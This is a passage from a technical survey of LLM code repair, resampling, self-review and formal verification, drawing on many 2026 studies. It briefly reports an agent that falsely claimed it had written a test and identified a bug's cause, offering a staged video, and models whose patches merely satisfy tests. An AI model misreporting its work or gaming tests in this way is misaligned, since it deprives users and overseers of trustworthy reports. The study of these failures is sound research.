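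The assumption that a program never moves back a stage is doubtful too. *SkillForge* (2026), a system for writing verified Dafny, restricts repairs to small edits because rewriting the whole program often introduces new errors while fixing old ones. In the extreme case, every failure sends the program back to the first stage, so it must pass all four in a row. With $\delta = 0.5$, that takes 30 tries on average instead of 8. In real loops, no repair in FORGE broke a check that an earlier draft had passed, but 6 of the 20 corrections to Nouri and colleagues' evasive driving function broke the program.

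The bound is still useful for rough planning if someone has measured $\delta$ for each stage on similar tasks. It cannot show whether repair is better than resampling, because it holds however the success rate is achieved, including by a loop that discards every failed attempt at a stage and starts that stage again.

### AlgoVeri and VeriContest

Two benchmarks from 2026 compare repair with resampling on verified code. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 77 textbook algorithms, such as balanced search trees and shortest paths, with equivalent specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The model writes both the program and the proof, then gets up to 15 repair rounds with the verifier's error messages.

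Google's Gemini-3 Flash kept improving as the rounds went on, and its pass rate in Dafny nearly tripled. After a further check removed solutions that cheated or used the wrong algorithm, it had solved 40.3% of the tasks in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, stopped improving after about three rounds.

Zhao and colleagues compared single drafts with repair chains of up to 15 rounds, using the same number of generations for each, but only for GPT-OSS-120B. Repair did no better than single drafts in any of the three languages, and long chains often did worse. Running ten separate chains, which took ten times as many generations, raised the model's Dafny score from 13.5% to 28.6%, so new starts still produced solutions that longer chains did not.

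Without the same test on Gemini-3 Flash, nobody can tell how much of its improvement came from the error messages. Its steady gains over 15 rounds suggest that the messages helped, but drawing fresh drafts also produces gains with every attempt.

The errors also varied by language. In Dafny, Gemini-3 Flash cleared most syntax and type errors in the first few rounds and then worked on the proof. In Verus, such errors remained common through all 15 rounds. For the 4/δ bound, compiling can therefore be the slowest stage in one language and a minor one in another.

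*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for repair. Its benchmark contains 1,006 programming contest problems in Verus. To test repair, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues gave six models the correct specification and code for 200 of these problems, so that only the proof was missing. In each repair round, each model received its last failed proof and Verus's error messages.

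| | One fresh draft | Ten fresh drafts | Ten repair rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.5% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 | not reported | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 2.0% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

Ten repair rounds allow up to 11 drafts, counting the first. The extra draft makes almost no difference, because GPT-5.5 had already proved 47.0% of the problems after nine rounds. Repair also beat fresh drafts at every budget tested for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its lead grew with the budget. For Qwen 3.6 and GLM-4.7-Flash, the two methods differed by only one or two problems out of 200.

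Repair had many problems left to solve because ten fresh drafts solved only 20.5% of them. If GPT-5.5 had a 10.5% chance on every problem, ten drafts would solve 67%, so its successes must cluster on a few easy problems, with $p$ close to zero on most of the others. Repair proved at least 53 of the problems that ten fresh drafts had left unsolved. This resembles the example with 12 invariants, which is also the median number in VeriContest's reference proofs. A failed proof may contain ten good invariants and two bad ones, and the next draft can keep the good ones.

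The gains shrank over time. GPT-5.5 solved 8.2% of the remaining problems in the second round but only 2.8% in the tenth. Some of this decline is expected, because the easiest problems are solved first, but a constant $\delta$ for the whole benchmark clearly doesn't fit these results.

Even after ten rounds, the success rate for proofs was far below the rate for code. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from the English description alone for 97.51% of the full benchmark at the first attempt, so the loop here mostly produced evidence for code that was already correct. Xie and colleagues also counted attempts rather than tokens. Because a repair prompt contains more text than a fresh one, repair's lead would be smaller for the same amount of computing.

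A smaller comparison also favors feedback. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) starts each repair run from the same specification and first draft as the run without repair. With budgets of up to five attempts, verifier-guided repair generally solved more tasks than fresh drafts did, or solved as many sooner.

### Feedback tested against a placebo

Well before these benchmarks, Olausson, Inala and colleagues tested self-repair in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023). They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama, all now obsolete. Once they counted the compute used for repair, the gains were often modest and sometimes absent. Explanations of the fault from a stronger model or from people helped considerably more than the model's own.

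Later studies used placebo controls, as in medical trials, to find out which part of the feedback matters. Verma tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 378 Python tasks. After a failure, the model received one of four prompts: the original task alone; the task with the failed program and a notice saying only that it was wrong; the failed program with the real test results; or that same prompt with a request to explain the failure first. The table shows the share of tasks solved within eight retries.

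| Retry prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and a bare notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Test results and a request to explain | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Starting again worked best for the two smaller models, tied for best for the largest, and used the fewest tokens. Giving the models the real test results raised scores by 0 to 2.6 points over the bare notice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. For these models, nearly all the benefit of the usual repair loop came from trying again.

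*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) studied even smaller models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and only on problems they had already failed eight times. This gave 290 pairs of model and task. For each pair, the model then had four more drafts with each prompt to find a solution.

| Retry prompt | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Original task only | 26 |
| Failed program with facts from the failed tests | 26 |
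| Facts from the failed tests only | 15 |
| Failed program with generic advice in the same format | 11 |
| Failed program only | 8 |

Giving real test facts led to 15 more solved cases than giving generic advice in the same form. But the facts only made up for the harm done by showing the failed program, so the total solved was the same as when starting again. The advantage over generic advice also reversed in a small separate sample, so it may not be robust.

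İşcan's *Form, Not Content?* (2026) tested whether lessons from past errors help AI models when added to the prompt or trained into the model. On 40 hard cases, the model solved 10 with the lessons in the prompt and 12 with the lessons' content removed. The version trained on the lessons solved 8, the same as a model with no extra training. With so few cases, the test could have missed a modest benefit.

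Test results are less informative than a verifier's output, so these studies' findings may not apply to formal proofs. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* ran a similar experiment in Lean on difficult math competition problems. It used Qwen3.6-27B, a general model with its reasoning mode turned off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialized proof model. For each problem, the researchers started from the same failed proof and varied what the model saw before it made four new attempts.

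| What the model saw besides the theorem | Qwen, solved of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover, solved of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to write a correct, complete proof | 45 | 34 |
| The instruction and a notice that an attempt had failed | 33 | 35 |
| Also its failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Also its failed proof and the true error message | 40 | 12 |
| Also its failed proof and a similar but wrong error message | 27 | 12 |
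| Also the true error message, without the proof | 41 | 30 |
| Also a similar but wrong error message, without the proof | 47 | 32 |
| Also another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

For Qwen, no form of feedback did clearly better than the plain instruction, which solved 45 problems. When the failed proof was in the prompt, the true error message more than doubled the successes and worked better than a wrong message. Testing only those conditions would make verifier feedback look very effective. Without the failed proof, true and wrong messages did about equally well.

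Most of Qwen's recovery came from 50 problems in which the failed proof used the syntax of Lean 3, an older version of the language that the current checker rejects. The true error message raised the number solved from 8 to 25 in that group, but only from 10 to 15 among the other 117. A line in the original prompt about the language version might have produced much of the same gain.

The same researchers also ran longer chains of up to 64 attempts on 11 problems per model. Qwen's repair chains, which included failed proofs and their true error messages, succeeded in 44.5% of runs, compared with 62.8% for fresh attempts. For DeepSeek-Prover, the figures were 24.5% and 75.3%. With so few problems, Qwen's difference could be due to chance, but DeepSeek-Prover's is unlikely to be. Repair also used far more tokens, since Qwen's repair prompts averaged about 9,100 tokens and its fresh prompts had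 115. With a limit of 200,000 tokens per run, repair trailed fresh attempts by 26 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for DeepSeek-Prover.

DeepSeek-Prover may have had an unfair disadvantage. Its developers had evaluated it with an older version of Lean's mathematical library, and many of its errors came from names that have since changed. An error message reporting an unknown name doesn't much help a model that hasn't learned the new name.

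### Anchoring on a failed draft

The placebo studies all found that showing a model its own failed work can do harm. Verma names anchoring as the likely cause. A model that sees its failed program in the prompt tends to make small edits to it, even when the whole approach is wrong. In Verma's experiments, 33–68% of retries with the failed program were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% of fresh drafts.

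In the robot example, a small edit corrected the code in the first draft of `Nearest`, so anchoring would have done no harm. If the model had tried to sort the readings with a faulty algorithm and return the first one, it might have spent many rounds patching the sort, while a fresh draft would probably have used a simple loop.

Distraction by a long prompt may contribute to these failures, but it is probably not the main cause. Verma added two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt and found no clear effect. In the Lean experiment, including the model's own failed proof in the prompt did a lot of harm, but replacing it with a failed proof of another theorem did little or none. That swap also reduced exact copying of the model's own proof from 16.6% to 0.6% for Qwen and from 60.8% to 1.6% for DeepSeek-Prover. Neither experiment proves that copying causes the failures, since a model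 may copy most when it can't generate a better alternative.

Larger models also anchor on their earlier answers. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) compared independent solutions with chains of revisions on 167 contest programming problems in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*. Independent solutions did better overall for Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller models, even when the chains included error messages from failed tests. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt made no real difference. But solutions in a chain were more alike than independent ones, and the models reasoned for much less time when they could see an earlier answer. In one chain, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the same program on its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts while it kept failing the same test.

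Gu and colleagues also found that independent solutions had a larger advantage when there was a better way to pick the right one. A program verifier makes that choice easy because it accepts a good draft and rejects the others. Resampling should therefore do well on verified code, which makes GPT-5.5's results on VeriContest more striking.

### When feedback pays

The strength of the model matters most. Repair gave Qwen 3.6 no clear advantage in either VeriContest or the Lean experiment, but GPT-5.5 more than doubled its success rate on the same VeriContest problems with the same kind of error messages. The difference between the studies is therefore unlikely to come only from the choice of Verus or Lean.

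Verma found a similar trend among small models. Across six configurations, the loss from showing the model its failed program shrank from 13.8 points for the weakest model to 1.9 for the strongest. Verma attributes this to stronger models having better first attempts to anchor on. First-attempt success alone cannot explain the VeriContest result, though, because only about a tenth of GPT-5.5's first proofs passed. It probably matters more whether a failed draft is close enough to correct to be worth keeping, and whether the model can tell which parts to change. Models stronger than GPT-5.5 have since come out, and they may well gain more from repair.

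Whether feedback does better than drawing more samples depends on the task, because some faults are local, such as a missing invariant, and others run through the whole design. de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models*, studied a task with faults of the second kind. Their models proposed structures for numerical formulas that solve differential equations, and a verifier tested each one. Of the 42 proposals refined after a rejection, 20 passed, about the same rate as for fresh proposals (25 of 55). Nearly all the proposals with no workable solution broke a condition on the structure as a whole, which a small edit would rarely fix.

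The same experiment suggests that showing models the results of earlier proposals can help where a repair request doesn't. When the models received detailed measurements from many earlier proposals, 55.0% of their new proposals passed, compared with 16.7% when they received no such record. The models may have used the record to learn which designs tend to work, without having to patch any one of them. De Curtò and de Zarzà caution that the groups also differed in how models were assigned to roles, so the record may not account for the whole difference.

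Feedback is most useful when it contains information the model lacked, such as a change in syntax, a counterexample or the exact invariant that failed. The verifier also has to check what the user cares about. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) re-tested methods for improving the readability, speed and security of generated code. On equal budgets, a loop with a static analyser beat picking the best of several drafts only on the number of issues the analyser itself counted. Another model, acting as judge, rated the loop's code lower. In a wider comparison of 66 methods, 51 scored better than a single draft, but only one clearly beat picking the best of several, about as many as chance would produce. A proof against a complete specification is a much better target than a count of warnings, but a loop driven by a weak specification can still satisfy the verifier without achieving what the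 user cares about.

The evidence favours having a weak model write fresh drafts, with the failed program left out of the prompt. When a strong model is working on proofs with many separate parts, the evidence favours keeping the failed proof and the verifier's messages in the prompt, at least for the first several rounds. When to start again is still uncertain, because VeriContest didn't test a mixture of repairs and fresh starts.

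## What happens when the model checks its own code

In a self-check, the model judges or corrects its own code without an outside tool. This requires only another prompt, not a formal specification, so it is the obvious substitute when nobody has set up a verifier. The weakness is that the same model writes and judges the code.

### Four kinds of self-check

A model can check its own code by rereading and revising it, grading it, writing tests for it, or simulating its execution. The table shows each method applied to the faulty version of the robot's smallest-reading function, in which the loop ends before the last sensor.

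| Self-check | What the model produces | What it can detect | How it could miss the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread and revise | A changed program, or no change | Slips that are visible in the text, such as a wrong loop bound | It takes the loop for the usual pattern and edits something else |
| Grade | A verdict on whether the code meets the requirement | Missing cases and misread requirements | It accepts the code |
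| Write tests | Inputs and expected outputs | Wrong outputs on those inputs, once something runs the tests | It never puts the smallest reading last |
| Simulate | A step-by-step account of one run and a predicted output | A wrong output on that input | It predicts that the loop reads every sensor |

When the model writes tests and a computer runs them, the check is partly external. Running the program produces its actual outputs, but the model chooses the inputs and the expected outputs.

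### Early findings on self-correction

Research on earlier models found that they were poor at correcting themselves. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy on reasoning problems fell when models revised their answers without outside feedback. Stechly and colleagues (2024) found that a sound external checker improved results on reasoning and planning tasks, while the model's own critique did not. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports that a later survey by Kamoi and colleagues found that models had more trouble finding errors than repairing them. SelfCheck, a method from the same period, had a model redo each step of its reasoning and compare the two versions. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) notes that SelfCheck's verdicts were right only 66.7% of the time.

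The models in those experiments are obsolete. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) still describes the question as contested, because self-feedback improves results on some tasks, and newer studies have measured its effect on code.

### Rereading and revising

If a model revises code without feedback, it can repair a wrong program or break a correct one. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, measured how often each happens. They took 800 C++ programs that people had submitted to programming contests, some correct and some not, and had a model look for bugs and fix them for up to 100 turns. The model saw only the current version, and hidden tests determined whether each version was correct.

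When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made one small edit at a time to programs that started out correct, 29.3% of its revisions to a correct version broke it, and only 6.2% of its revisions to a broken version repaired it. The damage rate exceeded the repair rate in 15 of the 16 combinations of two models, two editing styles, two sampling settings and two kinds of starting program, though in a few the gap was tiny.

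Whether revision pays also depends on how many drafts are correct to begin with. Let $s$ be that share, $\alpha$ the repair rate and $\beta$ the damage rate. One round of revision raises the share of correct programs only if

$$(1-s)\,\alpha > s\,\beta, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad s < \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

At the rates above, the limit is 17%, so a model that writes correct code more often than that would do better to leave its drafts unchanged. The limit rises to 58% in the most favourable combination, in which the model rewrote whole files that started out wrong. The repair rate there was 10.1% and the damage rate was 7.3%.

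Many runs also never settled. The model would make a change, undo it on a later turn and then make it again, and some of these cycles alternated between a correct and an incorrect program. Waiting until the model stops finding bugs is therefore a poor stopping rule. Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a direction in Qwen2.5-7B's internal activations that tracks whether the model treats a program as buggy. When they shifted the activations in the opposite direction, the model stopped editing, so it neither broke correct programs nor repaired faulty ones. The signal seems to control how readily the model edits and to do little to distinguish real bugs from false alarms.

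Both models are small, and people wrote the code, so the exact rates won't apply to a current coding agent. The inequality still applies, and anyone can measure $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the model they use.

### Grading

Grading does not change the code, so it cannot do damage directly. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models, which could not run code, whether short programs met their written requirements. Each of the more than 700 tasks had one correct program and one with a known fault, so the study could measure how often a model accepted wrong code and how often it rejected correct code. The table shows both error rates when the models were asked only for a yes or no.

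| | HumanEval: wrong code accepted | HumanEval: correct code rejected | QuixBugs: wrong code accepted | QuixBugs: correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% | 26.2% | 5.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% | 25.6% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 57.3% | 27.5% | 52.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7% | 35.9% | 40.0% | 40.0% |

HumanEval consists of short Python exercises, and QuixBugs consists of classic algorithms with known defects. On QuixBugs, Mistral accepted 40% of the wrong programs and 60% of the correct ones, so its approval was very weak evidence that a program was correct.

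Asking for an explanation and a proposed fix made most of the models stricter. GPT-4o went from rejecting 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs to rejecting 73.2%, while its acceptance of wrong ones fell to nearly zero. Of the explanations for rejecting correct code, 48.2% claimed a logic error, often with no input that would show it, and another 14.1% relied on a requirement the model had added itself. A program verifier can also reject correct code, as it did with the robot's second Dafny draft, but it identifies the specific condition it could not prove.

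Newer models may be better graders. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) had Claude Opus audit code against engineering constraints, such as a ban on a certain library, and compared the results with an automatic scorer's. The code met 96.3% of the constraints according to Opus and 95.0% according to the scorer. Where they disagreed, Opus was more lenient in 29 cases and stricter in 11. Tang concludes that models overstate their compliance.

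The evidence that the auditor overstated compliance is weaker than it looks. The 95.0% rate fits the 73 violations that Tang's scorer originally counted in 1,482 checks. Tang later traced 26 of these to faults in the scorer, such as reacting to keywords inside comments. The remaining 47 violations give a compliance rate of 96.8%, slightly above the auditor's figure. If the comparison used the uncorrected count, as it appears to have done, the corrected count shows no overstatement. A rule-based checker can also be wrong, but it repeats its mistakes exactly, so Tang could find the faulty rules, correct them and score everything again.

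### What a fallible judge does to a loop

Suppose a loop draws fresh drafts until the model's own grading accepts one. Let $p$ be the share of drafts that are right and $f$ the share of wrong drafts that the judge accepts, and suppose for now that the judge accepts every right draft. Out of $N$ drafts, the judge accepts $pN$ right ones and $(1-p)fN$ wrong ones. The share of accepted drafts that are right is therefore

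$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

| Share of drafts that are right | $f = 0.25$ | $f = 0.05$ | $f = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| 20% | 50% | 83% | 96% |
| 5% | 17% | 51% | 84% |
| 1% | 4% | 17% | 50% |

A judge that looks dependable on easy tasks can accept mostly wrong programs on hard ones. Suppose it accepts every correct draft and a quarter of the wrong ones. If half the drafts are correct, 80% of the programs it accepts are correct. If only one draft in twenty is correct, the figure drops to 17%, because the judge accepts almost five wrong drafts for every correct one. On the hardest of the three truck modules that Sevenhuijsen and colleagues tested, 5.8% of drafts passed formal verification. If those were the only correct drafts, about four in five of the programs this judge accepted would be wrong.

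Generating more drafts doesn't make the code a fallible judge accepts more likely to be correct. The loop stops at the first draft the judge accepts, and the share of accepted drafts that are correct is the same after 3 drafts as after 300. With a sound verifier, extra drafts raise the chance of finding a correct program and never cause the loop to return a wrong one. Measuring only how fast each loop converges would make the fallible judge look more efficient than it is. At $p = 0.05$, a sound verifier needs 20 drafts on average before it accepts one, while the judge with $f = 0.25$ needs about 3.5.

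Real judges also reject some right drafts. If they do so at rate $r$, the formula becomes

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)f}.$$

On QuixBugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the yes-or-no prompt rejected 40% of correct programs ($r = 0.40$) and accepted 5% of incorrect ones ($f = 0.05$). If 5% of drafts were correct ($p = 0.05$), 39% of the drafts it accepted would be right. With the prompt that also asks for an explanation and a fix, $r$ rose to 0.50 and $f$ fell to 0.025, which raises that figure to 51%. The stricter prompt would therefore be the better filter for critical code, although it raises more false alarms and needs about 21 drafts for each one accepted, instead of 13. This holds for a loop that discards rejected drafts. If the loop sends them back for revision, every false rejection also exposes a correct program to the damage that Wang-Lin and colleagues measured.

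### Errors that the writer and the judge share

The formula uses a single value of $f$ for all wrong drafts. If that were accurate, asking the judge several times would be a simple remedy. With $f = 0.25$ and three independent verdicts, a wrong draft would pass all three 1.6% of the time, and at $p = 0.05$ the share of accepted drafts that are right would rise from 17% to 77%.

Verdicts from one model are not independent, though. Suppose the robot's requirements mention that a reading of 0 means a sensor received no echo, so the function should ignore it. A model that overlooks this sentence while writing the code may well overlook it again while grading. Say that 20% of the wrong drafts contain such a shared misunderstanding, and that the judge always accepts these drafts but accepts only 6.25% of the other wrong ones. Then $f$ is still 0.25, but three verdicts raise the share of right programs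 from 17% to only 21%, and a hundred verdicts would hardly improve on that.

Shared errors also mean that published values of $f$ may be too low for self-checks. Jin and Chen's wrong programs contained faults that other people had inserted or collected, whereas the wrong drafts in a self-checking loop are ones the model judged good enough to submit.

Yin argues that when another model judges the code, its verdict comes from outside the first model but isn't independent if both tend to make the same mistakes. The result of running the program isn't affected by that shared tendency.

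In Song's experiment, several models reviewed 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6, over 900 sessions. Ten of the pieces were code modules and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. The errors found in two separate reviews by the same Claude model overlapped by 52.2%, compared with 37–46% for reviews by different models. Two reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

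This fits the idea of shared blind spots, but GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer. Pairing it with Claude did not do significantly better than using GPT-5.4 twice, and a weaker model from another company was no improvement on Claude. The records of Claude's reviews also lack its raw output, so nobody can check them fully. Reviewing the code in a new session, without the conversation that produced it, made no significant difference in Song's data. Even the best pair missed 43% of the errors.

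Using a different model to check the code may help less as models improve. Song cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more closely correlated errors.

### Simulating a run

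A model that could predict exactly what its code does would not need to run it. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, trained models to make such predictions. They recorded line-by-line runs of about 30 million Python functions, had another model describe the records in plain English, and trained on those descriptions. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions of a program's output.

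Meta's code model CWM correctly predicted the output of its own programs 57.7% of the time on contest problems from one collection. Training on both prediction and problem solving raised this to 80.2%.

Maimon and colleagues then used this skill in a loop. The model writes a program, simulates it on the sample tests in the problem statement, compares its predictions with the expected outputs, and then submits the program or revises it, up to nine times. On the same collection, the loop solved 63.2% of the problems. A version of the model trained only to solve problems solved 60.8% without the loop, and a version that ran the sample tests instead of simulating them solved 65.3%.

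The self-check repaired more programs than it broke. On tests the model never saw, 10.4% of programs went from wrong to right and 5.0% went from right to wrong. The loop repaired about 25% of the wrong first drafts and broke about 9% of the right ones. By the inequality above, revision at these rates increases the share of correct programs as long as fewer than about 74% of first drafts are right, and here 57.8% were.

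Without the special training, the same loop lowered first-try success rates. The rate for Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, fell by 10.6 points on one collection and 20.1 on the other, and CWM's fell by 4.8 and 7.4. The untrained models often predicted the wrong output and then ignored the feedback. Real execution is more useful to such models. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) returned real compiler errors and failed tests to four models. The two reasoning models improved steadily from round to round, although logical faults remained much harder to fix than crashes.

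Having the model simulate a program's execution is useful when running the program is slow or impossible. The simulation depends on outside information, since the expected outputs came from the problem statement. If engineers can run a controller on a test bench, the real run provides everything the simulation would, and more reliably. Maimon and colleagues note that the method works poorly on heavy arithmetic, and they tested it only on single-file contest programs.

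### Tests the model writes and runs

Coding agents now routinely write and run tests. Running them provides real evidence, and a failed test gives the model a concrete input to work on. *ReVeal* (2025) describes training a model to write better tests as it works, on the grounds that models lack reliable judgement without them.

When a model tests its own code, the expected output is the weak point, as it is in SemaPLC's test runs for industrial controllers. A model that misreads a requirement can make the same mistake in the code and the test. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that a wrong expected output can also lead the model to repair the code incorrectly.

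Poor choice of inputs is at least as common. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol write a Rust program for Zstd, a data-compression format, and scored the results on hidden tests. Luu ran each of 26 versions of the prompt 80 times at each of two effort levels. Most versions named a technique or tool, such as fuzzing, test-driven development or the Verus verifier.

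At the higher effort level, the agents usually got their own tests to pass, but the tests were weak. One feature of the format uses four streams of data, and an agent would test it with four identical streams, so the test could not reveal that the program had swapped two of them. Similarly, testing the robot's `Nearest` on four equal readings would not catch the version that skips the last sensor. Naming a technique in the prompt didn't help much, and the prompt with no extra instructions did well above average. Agents told to use formal methods mostly proved properties irrelevant to whether the program worked.

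Another agent has done much better with one of the same techniques, property-based testing. The tester writes a general rule instead of individual expected outputs, and a tool searches for inputs that break it. For `Nearest`, the rules would be the two postconditions. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that infers such rules from a Python module's code and documentation, then writes and runs the tests. Anthropic says it found hundreds of potential bugs in widely used libraries such as NumPy, SciPy and Pandas. People reviewed each one carefully before reporting it. This agent was designed around the technique, while Luu's agents received only a short instruction, which may account for much of the difference.

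Tests also count as evidence only if they ran. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes an agent using an earlier GPT-5 model that reported it had written a test and confirmed which change caused a bug. The agent supplied a convincing video, but the video came from an artificial browser set up to imitate the bug, and the agent had blamed the wrong change. The program that controls a loop should therefore run the tests and read the results itself instead of relying on the model's report.

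### Bugs found by reading

The strongest case for model review comes from security, where models now find serious faults by reading code. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found severe vulnerabilities in projects that had undergone years of automated testing with random inputs, and that some had gone unnoticed for decades. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Opus 4.6's successor, more than ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare identified 2,000 bugs, with a lower rate of false alarms than human testers.

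Reading code can also uncover faults that most tools can't recognise. A logic bug makes a program break one of its unwritten rules without crashing, for example by letting a customer claim the same refund twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to look for such bugs and finds that the simplest methods worked best.

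*The End of Code Review (2026)* argues that coding agents can replace human reviewers. Its main evidence is that the best systems' scores on a benchmark of real software issues rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But the benchmark uses each project's own tests to judge repairs, so it measures how well an agent satisfies an external check, not how well it would judge code without one.

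Finding bugs is also a different job from approving code. A bug finder succeeds with each real fault it reports, even if it misses many others, and someone can confirm each report. Anthropic's early search concentrated on memory errors because a crash or a memory-checking tool can confirm them. Approving code means judging that no serious fault remains, and a review that finds nothing is weak evidence of that. The Firefox figures show that code one model had finished searching could still have contained many faults that the next model would find. Most of these successes also came from reading other people's code, where the model could not repeat a misunderstanding from writing the code itself.

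After a review finds a flaw, the model still has to repair it. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 patch six recent, complex vulnerabilities. Few patches closed every known route of attack without changing how the program otherwise behaved. The models often added a guard that satisfied the tests but left the underlying cause in place.

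### Using self-checks on critical code

For safety-critical code, where the self-check happens in the process matters more than its average accuracy. If the model reviews its code before a sound verifier does, a wrong approval does little harm for any property in the specification, because the verifier will reject code that violates it. The remaining problem is false rejection, which a team can reduce by letting the model raise objections but not rewrite code that would have passed. If the model's review replaces the verifier, every wrong approval goes into the product, and the formula gives the share of accepted programs that are wrong.

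A verifier can't check requirements that nobody has formalised. The specification of `Nearest` contains no deadline and no rule for a silent sensor, and a Dafny proof would not reveal either gap. A model reading the code alongside the description of the robot might well notice both. In the British study of control-system incidents, the specification was the most common primary cause, so this kind of review could prevent accidents. It should be more useful when the model didn't write the code, and when it is told to list doubts instead of giving a verdict.

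When a model raises a doubt, engineers can often turn it into something a tool can check. For example, if they agree that silent sensors should be ignored, they can add that rule to the postconditions, and the verifier will check every later draft against it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports this kind of work on existing software, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Some requirements will be hard to check this way, such as whether a warning light makes sense to a tired driver. The model's opinion on these may still be useful, but a person has to decide.

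## How a program can pass the verifier and still be wrong

A sound verifier never accepts a program that violates its specification. But someone has to write the specification, and often a formal model of the code, and a mistake in either can let a wrong program through without an error message. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* describes this as a gap between the specification and the world, which remains even after a proof shows that the code meets the specification.

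Suppose the author of the robot's `Nearest` function forgets its first postcondition, that the result is no larger than any reading. Dafny then accepts this body:

```dafny
  m := d[0];
```

The function returns the first sensor's reading whatever the others show, so the robot would drive into anything that only the other sensors can detect.

If the author keeps the first postcondition, forgets the second (that the result is one of the readings), and adds a precondition that distances are never negative, a body that always returns −1,000,000 passes. The robot then acts as if an obstacle is always touching it and never moves, which is useless but safe. Dafny reports the same success in both cases.

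### Weak specifications

A specification is too weak if it allows some wrong outputs. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, measured how often models write specifications like this. They took 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and had models write a precondition and a postcondition for each in Verus. Then they tested the specifications themselves, using an extended Verus feature that turns a specification into Rust code that can run on concrete values. Each specification had to pass four kinds of test, shown here for `Nearest`:

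| Kind of test | Example | Faithful specification |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | Readings 5, 2 | Accepts |
| Invalid input | No readings | Rejects |
| Correct output | Readings 5, 2 and result 2 | Accepts |
| Wrong output | Readings 5, 2 and result 5 | Rejects |

The version of `Nearest` without its first postcondition would fail only the last test. Realistic wrong outputs are hard to invent, so Agarwal and colleagues collected them from successful Codeforces "hacks", in which a competitor writes an input that makes another competitor's program give a wrong answer.

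Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open models did so for 21.5% to 25.5%. Newer models have replaced several of these, so the rates are probably out of date.

Without the tests that used invalid inputs and wrong outputs, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 77% instead of 58%, so about a quarter of its apparently good specifications were too permissive. Some of these only admitted invalid inputs, which usually makes the program harder to prove, but the dangerous ones admitted wrong outputs.

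Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a faulty specification, and found that it could solve 153 of them in Python. For those problems, the model could write a program that handled every case, but it left some cases out when it described the program in logic.

GPT-5.3 Codex also did poorly at checking its own specifications. It approved 49 of the 191 (25.7%) that compiled but failed a test. Like the self-checks on code, this check relies on the same model that made the mistake.

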